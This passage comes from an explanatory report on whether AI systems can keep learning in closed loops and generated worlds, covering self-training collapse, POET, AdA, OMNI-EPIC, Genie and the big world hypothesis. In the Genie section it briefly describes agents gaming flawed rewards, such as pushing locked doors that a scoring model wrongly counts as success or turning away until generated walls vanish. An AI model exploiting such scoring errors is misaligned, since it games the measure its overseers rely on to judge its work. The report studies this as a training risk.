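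*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a sharper decline in an experiment where a program graded code. The share of programming problems that a model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. In *RISE* (2026), two other methods, whose rewards came from verifiable answers, stayed stable. In a version without verifiable rewards, the average training reward fell from 0.56 to zero by step 60, and the model ended up producing repetitive text that never stopped.

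Even stable loops can have diminishing returns. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own verified output in four independent runs. It never collapsed, but the second round of training brought about a quarter of the first round's gain on easier problems and a little over half on harder ones.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how a model's score can rise with no new information. They study rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers, and show that such rewards strengthen the preferences the model already has. If a model answers a question correctly six times out of ten, rewarding its most common answer can raise that to ten out of ten, but if it gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten, the same training can reduce its score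 to zero. With every such method they tested, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness. In preliminary tests, rewards based on an independent check did not cause a collapse.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds a similar pattern across 1,250 papers. Systems improve themselves most reliably when a formal verifier checks them and least reliably when they assess themselves. Most of those papers are months old, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the experiments.

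Wang and colleagues also found that outside material helped after a loop ran out of new information. They trained a small model on each round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data were for it to predict. In the basic loop, this difference reached zero one round before accuracy peaked. When it reached zero in their improved loop, they stopped the loop and switched to questions from public mathematics collections, and the average score rose by a further 2.1 points. The model still wrote the answers itself, so only the questions came from outside.

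### Why the limit does not bind in mathematics or games

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how the usual measures of information can mislead. The rules of chess and the training program are short, so by those measures a network that learned from them alone has learned almost nothing. Yet it beats the best human players. This happens because the measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already have worked out every consequence of the rules. Real observers, with limited computing power, can learn a great deal from consequences they had not had time to work out.

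Zenil and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept the data processing inequality but define accessible information as the most that any procedure can extract from the available evidence within a given computing budget. A larger budget can raise this amount, up to the limit that the inequality sets. In the locker example, a machine containing the yes-or-no program always has 20 bits, but after 12 guesses the model has probably extracted almost none of the missing bits.

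The main reply to the claim that a closed loop runs out of information is that in mathematics every theorem already follows from the axioms, so a mathematician or a machine lacks only the derivation. Given the axioms, a theorem adds zero bits of information. The inequality implies only that this amount cannot rise above zero, which does not limit what a machine can prove. The Lean-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude drew on a great deal of outside input, but the inequality does not rule out a sealed system finding one, given enough time. The same is true of games, because the rules determine which moves are best.

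Computation still has to be reliable. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained on increasingly large problems, using answers it had assembled from its answers to smaller ones. On a grid route-finding task, 99.1% of the assembled answers were correct in round 1 and 93.8% in round 12. When the model answered the larger problems directly, every answer was wrong. Breaking problems into parts let the model extend what it could already do, but without a check on the answers, mistakes accumulated.

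The reply does not cover facts that cannot be derived from anything inside the machine, such as which locker holds the parcel, who won an election after the machine was sealed, or whether people still find a joke funny. Many scientific facts can be derived in principle but may be hard to derive in practice. The melting point of a new alloy follows from known physics, for example, but calculating it may take more work than melting a sample. For such facts, a sealed system is limited by how much computing it can do and how accurate its physics model is.

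Zenil and colleagues are more cautious about general self-improvement than about mathematics or games. A chess program can rely on a fixed win condition, but a system that expands into new fields may also have to improve its own evaluator. The more of the evaluation the system does itself, the greater the risk that it mistakes agreement with itself for being right. They ask what could then prove the system wrong.

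### A generated world whose unknowns never end

A generated world can also contain unknowns of its own, which an agent inside it can learn about only by acting. By Zhu and Van Roy's definition, such a world keeps supplying useful information if some agent can keep increasing the bit-equivalent, the information needed to earn a given reward, in proportion to time.

The measure counts only information that can improve the agent's choices. Suppose a bandit has 1,000 actions, each with a hidden reward that could be any number between 0 and 1. If there is no noise, trying an action once reveals its reward to unlimited decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But the agent can use that information only to choose among 1,000 actions, so the bit-equivalent cannot exceed about 10 bits.

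Even with an infinite number of actions, an agent learns ever more slowly if the actions' rewards are unrelated. After a million tries, it can do no better than go back to the best action it has tried, and identifying one action in a million takes about 20 bits. After a billion tries, it takes about 30.

The insatiable bandit avoids this by letting the agent combine choices and earn the total of all the hidden numbers it selects from an endless list. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Knowing one more number exactly raises the average reward by about 0.083, because the agent can include it when it is positive and leave it out otherwise. Each additional dozen therefore adds about one point, however many numbers the agent already knows. Zhu and Van Roy show that a version in which every try either succeeds or fails is also open-ended, so rewards do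 not have to grow without limit.

Not every agent keeps learning forever in this environment. One that considers only the first 100 numbers can never use more than 100 bits. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent draws a plausible guess about the hidden facts and acts as if it were true. This also fails, because the agent guesses at the whole endless list and tries to include every number it guesses is positive. Since untested numbers average −1, the expected reward falls towards minus infinity as the set grows. The method that works applies Thompson sampling to the start of the list and gradually extends the part it considers.

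So a synthetic world can be open-ended in this sense, provided its unknowns never run out. That is hard for a computer program to achieve, because programs usually produce random-looking numbers with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence. If the seed has 256 bits, the sequence contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty, however long it runs, and the bit-equivalent can never exceed that. Strictly speaking, such a world is not open-ended. In practice the agent would probably never notice. Finzi and colleagues explain that no observer with realistic computing power can tell a strong generator's output from pure chance without the seed. Numbers drawn from physical noise in the hardware would remove the limit, but they would be a form of inflow.

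### Whether random unknowns are worth learning

An agent in the insatiable bandit can learn forever, but what it learns about one hidden number does not help it with the next, or with anything outside that world. Finzi and colleagues distinguish random information from structural information, which consists of patterns that a learner can reuse. They define epiplexity as the amount of structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A file of randomly generated passwords takes many bits to store, but a model can learn almost nothing reusable from it. Photographs of animals contain patterns that can help with other tasks, and randomly shuffling their pixels destroys those patterns.

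One rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and add up how far its loss is above its final level at each step of training. On pure static the loss barely falls, so the total is close to zero. Zhu and Van Roy's definition doesn't separate static from learnable structure in this way, because it counts whatever raises the reward within a single environment. It therefore shows that an agent can keep learning in a sealed world, but not whether what it learns is useful elsewhere.

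Rich structure can arise from few random bits. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and these few rules produce objects that travel across the grid and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate the grid, but one with less does better by learning what the objects are and how they behave. A sealed world built on simple rules with complicated consequences is therefore more likely to stay interesting than one that only keeps producing random numbers. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the patterns will be useful for any particular task.

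Any such world still has a finite description. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* turns this into a theorem using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Let $H_n$ be everything that a fixed program has produced after $n$ steps. Anyone can reproduce it by running the program from its starting state and stopping at step $n$, so

$$K(H_n)\le K(\text{program and starting state})+2\log_2 n+\text{a constant}.$$

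For a program that takes a million bits to describe, a billion steps of history add only about 60 bits to this bound. The theorem implies that no fixed program can keep adding something at every stage that cannot be compressed into what came before. That would require something else to change over time, such as the information available from outside.

The theorem is correct, but it is odd to demand incompressible novelty. The paper acknowledges that a short program can list every possible history, but answers that picking out a worthwhile one would take extra information. Often it takes very little. The phrase "the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts" identifies a single proof, and a short program could in principle find it by checking every candidate in order of length. By Kolmogorov's measure, that proof contains almost no new information beyond the statement and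 the checker, although people have searched for a proof for more than 150 years.

The measure also counts irrelevant information. If we connect the same program to a device that records a coin flip at every step, its history gains about one bit of incompressible information per step. This satisfies a weaker form of the condition, which the paper shows is enough for the theorem. The program then has an endless supply of outside information, but all of it is about the coin.

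## How far agents have got in generated worlds

The insatiable bandit shows that a sealed world can keep an agent learning forever, but the skill the agent learns, adding up random numbers, is useful to few people. Since 2019, researchers have generated more structured worlds and trained agents in them for days or weeks. Learning has tended to slow down or stop, for reasons that depend mainly on how the environments are made. A program can vary a fixed list of parameters, a language model can write each environment as code, or a learned world model can generate each environment frame by frame.

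### POET and its obstacle courses

In chess self-play, the opponent improves but the game stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of practice at a fixed task such as winning at Go will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics, so the environment has to change too. Their program, POET, invents environments while training agents to solve them. They tested it on two-dimensional obstacle courses, where each agent was a neural network controlling a two-legged walker. A few numbers described each course, including its stump height, gap width and ground roughness.

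POET starts with an easy course and an untrained walker. Each course has its own walker, which trains only on that course. When a walker is doing well, POET makes randomly altered copies of its course, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and adds the most novel of the rest. From time to time, it tests the walkers on one another's courses, and if one does better than a course's own walker, a copy of it replaces that walker. When there are too many courses, POET archives the oldest. It still compares new courses with the archived ones, so it does not keep generating the same course.

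An earlier program, which evolved mazes together with agents to solve them, kept a maze only if some agent could already solve it. POET also keeps courses that no walker can cross yet if they look learnable, so the difficulty can rise faster. The takeovers were essential. New walkers failed on hard courses that POET had solved, both when the researchers trained them directly on those courses and when they trained them on gradually harder versions first.

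Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a person who watches the courses develop. Random changes make later courses hard to predict, but each change is small, so a course's ancestors help the person predict what it will look like. They expect POET to level off, however, once its walkers can cross every terrain POET's parameters can describe.

### Counting new challenges

A program can easily inflate its number of new environments by making trivial variations or impossible courses. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) propose a stricter measure, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested on every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker later solved it. If a run produces 100 courses, and existing walkers can already cross 60 of them and no walker ever crosses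 another 25, the count rises by at most 15.

What counts as new therefore depends on the walkers. A person might be bored by the two-hundredth rocky slope even if no walker trained so far can cross it, so a rising count does not show that a human observer would find the system open-ended.

By this measure, the original POET stopped innovating after about 20,000 rounds because it had run out of meaningfully different combinations of stumps, gaps and roughness. Enhanced POET replaces the list of numbers with a small neural network that returns the height of the ground at any horizontal position. The network starts simple, producing flat or sloping ground, and random changes add new parts to it. In theory, it can grow to describe any landscape at any level of detail.

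This kind of terrain has no list of stump heights to compare, so the program needs another way to tell whether a course is new. Enhanced POET ranks all the walkers, past and present, by how well they do on each course, and treats two courses as different if the rankings differ. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised can step over stumps but wastes energy on flat ground, so it may rank higher on a course with stumps than on a flat one.

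Suppose there are five walkers, and their ranks become evenly spaced numbers from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst. On flat ground the high-stepper comes last, so the five scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5. On a gentle slope the order stays the same, and the distance between the two courses is zero. On a course full of stumps, the high-stepper comes first and each of the others drops one place. The distance from flat ground is then

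$$\sqrt{4\times 0.25^2+1^2}\approx 1.12.$$

A course's novelty is its average distance from the five courses most similar to it. Before ranking the scores, the program caps very low and very high ones, so differences between two complete failures, or between two walkers that have both mastered a course, do not count. On the old stump-and-gap courses, this method produced the same variety as the hand-designed measure but needed about 82% more computation. Its advantage is that it does not depend on stumps or gaps, so it could work in a different kind of world.

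Enhanced POET ran for 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The number of new courses it had invented and solved was still rising at the end, though a little more slowly after round 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. The researchers then took courses from early, middle and late in five runs and trained two standard learning algorithms on each, with as much computation as POET had spent on it. The algorithms solved many of the early courses but did far worse on the middle and late ones, even when training began on flat ground and the terrain was gradually raised to its full height. POET trains its walkers with one of these algorithms, so the difference came from its invention of courses and its exchange of walkers between them.

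Wang, Lehman and colleagues nonetheless expect the count to flatten eventually, because in such a simple world the walker will run out of new terrain it could physically cross. The more expressive generator is no longer limited by a list of obstacles and can draw endless landscapes, but the walker's body and its single goal of getting to the other end stay fixed, so the body now sets the limit.

### XLand, AdA and the 25 billion tasks

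XLand, DeepMind's generated 3D world, is much richer. DeepMind trained its agent AdA there to work out the rules of each task for itself. AdA gets several tries at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and remembers earlier tries.

In one test task from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the agent, AdA, must hold a black cube, but there is no black cube in the room. One hidden rule creates it when the right two objects meet, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tries out combinations at first, then repeats the successful one more and more efficiently. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as the 100 people who also tried them.

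Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA plateaus after about a month of training, and attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. Two of them, Edward Hughes and Feryal Behbahani, helped lead the AdA project, so this is an informed judgement, but the AdA paper does not report a plateau. Training took about five weeks, one for a smaller teacher agent and four for AdA, and the paper states that AdA was still improving at the end. In a separate comparison of networks of different sizes, gains had slowed for all of them. The plateau is therefore an extrapolation from a slowdown near the end of the run.

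Hughes and colleagues also describe XLand as having 25 billion possible task variants. That is only the size of the pool that XLand's developers drew before training, which combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games (each a goal and some rules). The generator allows at least $10^{40}$ tasks.

AdA did not run out of tasks even in this pool. It trained for 100 billion steps, and each try takes at least 75 steps, so it made at most about 1.3 billion tries. Even if it never repeated a task, it could have trained on only about one task in twenty.

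A more likely explanation is that the tasks were too similar. The team's estimate of $10^{40}$ assumes only four shapes and three colours, which make a dozen kinds of object. These can be arranged in an enormous number of ways and still give an agent few new kinds of thing to learn.

When AdA's tasks all took place in one empty room with varied starting positions, increasing network size beyond a certain point made performance worse. With varied landscapes and an equally large pool of tasks, performance kept improving with size over a wider range. The two groups of networks started from different teachers, so AdA's team treats the comparison as only indicative. AdA also failed a test that people passed, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Its training tasks almost never called for this. In early experiments, showing AdA a human demonstration helped with some tasks but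 could not make up for what its training tasks lacked.

Most randomly chosen XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the training program kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA predicted its own reward least accurately, and trained it only on those. This selection greatly improved the agent, and the archived tasks became more complex as the agent improved. However, the method can only choose from the tasks in the pool.

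Earle and Togelius (2024), in *Autoverse*, are similarly sceptical of the whole field. They write that no one had yet seen "literally open-ended learning" in such environments, and that learning generally stops at a fairly low level. They mainly suspect that the worlds are too poor, and compare them to a bare white room without toys, where even an able and eager learner would pick up little. They also suspect that agents starting from nothing rarely happen on the actions that earn a reward.

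Earle and Togelius's own system, Autoverse, lets a program change a game's rules as well as its map. The games take place on a grid, and each rule replaces one small pattern of tiles with another. A random change might turn a wall into food whenever the player pushes against it, which would reward the player for eating the walls. Earle and Togelius kept the games in which a search program took longest to find the best solution, assuming these were the most complex. Most of the resulting games were chaotic, with most tiles changing at every step. They suggest that this is partly because a search takes longer when it never reaches the same state twice. The difficulty score therefore favoured games that were close to random noise, and a system with changeable rules instead of a fixed list of parameters still needed a good way to judge which games are worth playing.

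### Environments written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models both to write environments and to judge them. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned and tasks they have failed. To create a new task, it picks one from the archive at random, retrieves similar ones, and prompts a language model for a next task that is interesting and that the agent can learn. The failed tasks help the model judge what is still too hard.

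The model describes a task in ordinary language, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and is then prompted to turn the description into a Python program with four main parts. The first places the agent and the bridge, the second advances the simulation one step, the third rewards progress, and the fourth ends the attempt if the agent falls. If the code does not run, the system returns the error messages to the model, and it abandons the task after five failed corrections. Because the model writes the reward as well as the scene, it can make very different tasks from the same objects. With a ball and a moving target, for example, it could reward the agent for hitting the target or for steering the ball around it.

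The model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. For example, kicking a ball into a goal from a slightly different spot is learnable but not worth adding. The system needs this second check because the model that proposes tasks sees only part of the archive, and because models are often better at judging ideas than producing them. An agent then trains on each accepted task, starting from skills it learned earlier, and an automatic detector decides whether it succeeded.

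Faldor and colleagues chose a language model as judge because earlier formulas for interestingness failed when programs optimised against them. A model trained on much of the internet has absorbed many examples of what people find worthwhile. Using one avoids the problem that produced chaos in Autoverse, but it makes human starting material central to the system. A sealed copy would also keep applying the tastes in its training text, even as people's interests changed.

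In these experiments the code could use only the PyBullet physics simulator, and the agents were copies of one simple robot. It resembles R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and has six actions: doing nothing, moving forward or back, turning left or right, and jumping. It can push a ball, but it has no hands, so it could never learn to tie a knot however well the language model described the task. The researchers chose the simple robot to save computation. They designed the method to work with other robots, and they want later versions to modify simulators or write new ones.

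### A space that contains every environment

In 2019 Jeff Clune, a senior researcher on both POET and OMNI-EPIC, coined the term "Darwin Complete" for a generator that can produce any possible learning environment. The term echoes "Turing complete", which describes a programming language that can express any computation. Faldor and colleagues point out that Python is Turing complete, so a system free to write any Python program could in principle create any environment a computer can simulate, from a logic puzzle to a quest to build a computer inside Minecraft.

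A Darwin Complete generator has no limit on the kinds of simulated environment it can express, but most of what it can express is useless. With 100 possible symbols per character, there are $10^{2{,}000}$ strings of 1,000 characters, and almost none of them are working programs. Most of the working ones describe worlds that are trivial, repetitive or impossible to learn from. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the space could make the search for good environments intractable. Evolution searched a vast space of this sort, but it needed billions of years and an immense population.

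In practice, a language model that can write any program is still limited to the programs that it is likely to write and that its filter accepts. If the model gives an unusual environment a probability of one in a trillion, a system that trains an agent on each accepted task will almost certainly never reach it by chance. Adding each success to the archive can help, because a task that is improbable at the start may become an obvious next step after 50 others.

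The limit on description length still applies, but it matters little here because there may be far more environments that people would find worth exploring than any agent could get through.

### Learned world models

A learned world model is trained on recordings to predict the next frame from the recent frames and the player's action, so nobody has to write its rules. It predicts that a dropped glass will fall because glasses fell in those recordings. Large enough networks could in principle imitate almost any environment that an agent can see and act in, so they are another possible route to Clune's universal space. Hughes and colleagues expect that learned worlds, combined with learned reward models, could provide far more numerous and realistic tasks than hand-built generators can.

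DeepMind's Genie series is the best known of these models. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the second version, it said that a shortage of rich and varied environments had long held back the training of general agents, and suggested that Genie 2 could supply a limitless curriculum of new worlds. The next version, in 2025, let a user explore a generated scene in real time and change the world during play by typing an instruction. It ran at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for minutes, according to the abstract of a NeurIPS keynote, *Genie 3*.

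DeepMind soon tested an agent in these worlds. SIMA 2, introduced in November 2025, is built on DeepMind's Gemini model and plays 3D games by following instructions. It first learned from recordings of people playing. Then one Gemini model set it new tasks, another scored its attempts, and DeepMind used the scored attempts to train the next version. Without further human demonstrations, later versions succeeded at tasks that earlier ones had failed. DeepMind also began to apply this method in worlds generated by Genie 3.

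The method resembles Absolute Zero, but Absolute Zero ran each program on a computer to find out what it did. In a Genie world, a neural network generates what happens next, and in SIMA 2's training another network scores whether the attempt succeeded. If a door that should have stayed locked opens when the agent pushes it, and the scoring model counts this as a success, the agent learns to push locked doors.

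The newest version, Genie 4, arrived on 27 October 2026. According to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), it added sound, better physics and more natural human movement. At first only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), but DeepMind has since opened it to some subscribers and to software developers. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, describes the model as a step towards an unlimited range of realistic environments.

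The same page lists training agents such as SIMA among future applications and reports no results from it. It also describes an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a multi-step plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation runs. The Gemini model supplies the instructions that a human player would otherwise type. The whole process could therefore run without a person, with one model steering the world, another acting in it and a third scoring the results.

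Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. AdA trained on up to six tries at each task, which take four minutes at 40 seconds each, so many of its training episodes would not fit. A later experiment with AdA used sessions of more than half an hour. Details in a Genie 4 world can also change over time, and objects can disappear, especially in longer sessions or after several typed changes. If an agent in the hidden-rule task set down a yellow sphere and returned to find it gone, it could not tell whether it had triggered a rule or the model had failed to preserve the sphere.

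Mistakes in a generated world could be worse than noise if the agent learns to exploit them. If walls sometimes vanish while out of view, an agent rewarded for getting past one may learn to turn around until it disappears. A hand-written simulator can have bugs too, but a programmer can find and fix the faulty line. Nobody can correct a learned world so precisely, because its behaviour is spread across a very large number of adjustable numbers.

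Longer sessions and better memory would ease these problems, and successive versions of Genie have improved quickly. But an unlimited number of scenes does not guarantee unlimited variety. XLand's 25 billion tasks drew on a small set of shapes and rules, and a learned world draws on whatever its model absorbed during training.

### Worlds made from recordings

A learned world model gets its material from recordings of places that already exist. Bruce and colleagues trained the first Genie, in 2024, on unlabelled internet videos, mainly of people playing platform games. In Genie 4, DeepMind's video model Gemini Omni anchors the worlds in real-world appearance and behaviour. Such a model is a compressed record of things that people filmed and worlds that people designed. It can combine what it has learned into scenes that no one has recorded, such as a landscape made of stained glass, but the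 way the glass catches the light in that scene ultimately comes from real glass and people's pictures of it.

The generators therefore differ in how much human starting material they need, as well as in what limits them.

| Generator | What limits the environments | Human starting material |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (POET, XLand) | The obstacles, objects and rules on the designers' list, and the agent's body | Little: a simulator and a hand-written generator |
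| Code from a language model (OMNI-EPIC) | What the model is likely to write and accept, and what the simulator can represent | Very large: internet text, plus a physics simulator |
| Learned world model (Genie) | What the recordings covered, and how long the world stays consistent | Very large: video recordings |

Researchers have seen progress slow or stop in the systems with the least human material. The systems with richer worlds got that richness from human material. This is not a controlled comparison, because the systems also differ in age, computing budget and purpose. AlphaZero also got far in board games with little starting material. If an agent in a learned world kept improving for years, that would be strong evidence that it did not need live contact with the outside world during that time. It would not show that the agent could have managed without human starting material, since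 its world would have been learned from that material.

Every stage of SIMA 2's training draws on human material. It is built on Gemini, which was trained on human text, it learned to play from human players, and other versions of Gemini set and score its tasks. Removing people from the later rounds of training is a real achievement, but a system of this kind would still contain a great deal of human culture if it were sealed off.

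The limit on information also restricts what an agent can learn about reality in such a world. The agent might discover a faster way down a ski slope that no one in the recordings had tried. Whether the technique works on real snow depends on how accurately the model simulates friction, and the agent cannot find errors in the simulation by practicing inside it.

Video is also an uneven record, because people film some things far more often than others and a camera can't capture how heavy an object feels. A world model fills these gaps with plausible guesses. If developers removed all footage of ice from the training data and then prompted the model to generate a frozen lake, the ice would be a guess. An agent could practise on that lake for years and become very good at moving across it, but it would have learned only how the generated ice behaves.

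## The physical world as a source of novelty

The frozen lake illustrates a more general argument for contact with the physical world. A simulator contains only what its makers wrote or its data recorded. The real world also contains many effects that nobody has modelled, so an agent there always has something left to find.

Simulators surprise their makers, as the Game of Life shows, but every such surprise follows from the rules. In the physical world, a system can also encounter a cause that no one's rules included, and at least three machines have done so.

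### Three devices that exploited stray physics

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the best-known case in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewire, and let an evolutionary program configure one corner of it, a grid of 100 cells set by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to give one steady output for a tone of 1,000 cycles per second and another for a tone of 10,000. Thompson left out the clock, the regular pulse that digital circuits use to keep time. This made the task look nearly hopeless, because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second and the tones repeat tens of thousands of times more slowly.

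The program began with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of sound, scored the output, and bred the next 50 from the better ones. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations take about two weeks. By the end, the circuit separated the tones perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at a fixed value one at a time and found that about a third of them mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed their values. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through electromagnetic coupling or the shared power supply. The circuit also performed worse when he loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, and it worked reliably only within a range of about ten degrees Celsius.

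A standard digital simulator would not have captured these effects, because it treats a cell as a switch that is either on or off, so a cell with no connection to the output cannot affect it. An evolutionary program running in such a simulator could not have found this circuit, though it might have found another.

In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, by having a program connect real transistors through a board of switches. Some of the best-scoring circuits did not oscillate. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, then amplified them. To reproduce this in simulation, Bird and Layzell would have had to model the wiring as an aerial and the other equipment in the room as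 transmitters, and they had no reason to do either.

The third machine is much older. In the late 1950s Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist, put electrodes into a solution of ferrous sulphate. Current between the electrodes made fine threads of iron grow, and threads that received no current tended to dissolve. Pask supplied more current whenever the threads responded in a way he wanted. After about half a day, the structure could tell a sound of 50 cycles per second from one of 100, although he had not installed a microphone. The evidence is thinner than for the other two because it rests largely on Pask's own brief accounts.

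Peter Cariani argues in *To Evolve an Ear* (1993), his analysis of Pask's work, that most learning machines can only find new combinations of what their existing sensors measure. A program attached to a camera may detect increasingly subtle patterns in light, but it will never start to detect sound. Pask's device, by contrast, acquired a new kind of measurement. A simulated creature can also grow new sensors, but only for quantities that the program already computes, so it cannot evolve an ear in a simulated world without sound.

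### Why the omitted effects were hard to include

None of these devices depended on an unknown law of nature. Physicists understood electromagnetic coupling and radio reception well, and an engineer could have added either to a simulator. The difficulty is knowing beforehand which effects to add. Adding them all is impractical because a simulation of every field and voltage in a chip would run far more slowly than the chip itself, where these effects occur without any extra computation.

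Real tests take time that nobody can shorten. At five seconds per test, a single chip would need about seven years to run one test for every game of chess that AlphaZero played against itself.

The three devices also fall well short of open-endedness. Each had a fixed target that a person had chosen, and once Thompson's circuit separated the tones perfectly, it could not improve further on that target. Physical contact widened the range of available solutions but supplied no new problems. The circuit is also a doubtful case of learnable novelty, because Thompson could not fully explain how it worked and its design depended on one particular piece of silicon. He later tested candidate circuits on several chips under different conditions, which favours designs that rely less on the quirks of any one chip.

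### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis gives a more general reason why an agent should never run out of things to learn. It says that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in Jeen, 2024, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). Such an agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep revising them.

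Faster computers allow bigger agents and better simulators, but Javed and Sutton argue that this need not shrink the gap, because the world becomes more complex too. Better sensors reveal more detail, and the world fills up with more capable machines, each of which is hard to predict. For example, random moves are nearly enough to simulate a beginner at Go, whereas simulating AlphaZero requires running AlphaZero itself.

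Sensors give a clearer reason for contact with the real world than machines do. A better microscope may show structures in a real cell that no one has seen, but in a simulated cell it can show only the values that the program computes. However, a computer with no outside connection can hold a large population of agents, each of which is part of the others' environment. As the agents all become more capable, each one's environment becomes harder to predict.

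Jeen contrasts the hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. They observe that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even when trained on different kinds of data, and suggest that the networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, Jeen argues, agents trained in a simulated world built from such a model should cope with the real one without further training. He expects the real world to remain too big for this in the short run, but less so in the long run.

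However, convergence is weak evidence on this question, because it may only show that the networks represent the contents of people's recordings in the same way. Models trained on textbook circuits could match completely and all leave out the coupling that Thompson's circuit used.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the big world hypothesis by placing the agent inside its environment. The paper's example is the Game of Life on an infinite grid, which can run any algorithm, including a learning agent built out of cells. The agent occupies a finite patch of the grid, so its memory is finite, and however large it grows, it is always smaller than its world.

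They then define a quantity called interactivity. Let $K$ again stand for Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length. For the agent's next $T$ steps of behaviour,

$$\text{interactivity}=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}).$$

An agent scores high on interactivity when its behaviour is complicated on its own but predictable from its history. Repeating one action scores almost nothing because the agent's future is simple, and so does acting at random, because the agent's past does not help predict what comes next. Lewandowski and colleagues note that this resembles the balance between novelty and learnability in the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent pursuing a practical version of the measure does worse if it ever stops learning.

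The experiment used no environment, and the agent observed only its own actions. Its reward was the difference in error between a predictor frozen at the current moment and one that kept learning. A network made only of linear layers sustained this reward by producing a wave whose shape kept changing, and deeper linear networks scored higher. Networks with the usual nonlinear units collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

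So an agent can need to learn endlessly without a physical world. But like the insatiable bandit, it produces little that people want, because it learns only about its own wave.

### Building a simulator that is big enough

If the size of the world relative to the agent is what matters, perhaps people can build a big enough simulated world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski et al., 2024) sets two criteria for one. Increasing the agent's capacity should always improve its performance, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

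They measure capacity $c$ as the amount of information that the agent can hold about what it has seen, and error as how much worse its forecasts are than those of someone who remembers everything. An environment is $k$-complex if the lowest possible error shrinks as

$$\mathcal{L}(c)=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{c^{k}}\right),$$

which means in proportion to $1/c^k$, up to constant factors. With $k=1$, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth, however large the agent already is. Compare an environment where the error is $e^{-c}$. At a capacity of 10 the error is already below 0.0001, so any further capacity is nearly worthless. Kumar and colleagues say that existing tests of continual learning behave more like this. A common one shows a network images of handwritten digits and abruptly scrambles the pixels in a new way for each task, which is unlike the gradual change that agents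 meet in the world.

The second criterion doesn't require the world to change. For example, a courier might be able to remember only 50 of a city's 5,000 streets. The city stays the same, but as deliveries keep moving to new districts, the courier does best by continually learning the local streets and forgetting distant ones.

Kumar and colleagues used Rule 110 as their example, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries defines the whole rule. Yet an infinite row can carry out any computation. They simulated a ring of 32 cells and trained a neural network, given only 16 of them, to predict those 16 up to 16 steps ahead while the hidden cells kept affecting them. For the longer-range predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved its error. Some networks gradually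 lost the ability to learn, and pulling their weights back towards their starting values helped.

The ring has about 4.3 billion possible states, so it is big only compared with the small networks in the test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with unlimited capacity could encode everything. An agent would need more capacity to encode a longer ring, but the extra length would add no new kind of thing to find, because every surprise comes from the same eight entries.

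A small agent may keep learning because it keeps forgetting. What it relearns is new to the agent but not to an observer with a better memory, just as a street the courier has forgotten is familiar to the people who live there. A big world simulator could therefore meet both criteria and still produce nothing novel to a human observer.

### Experience without human data

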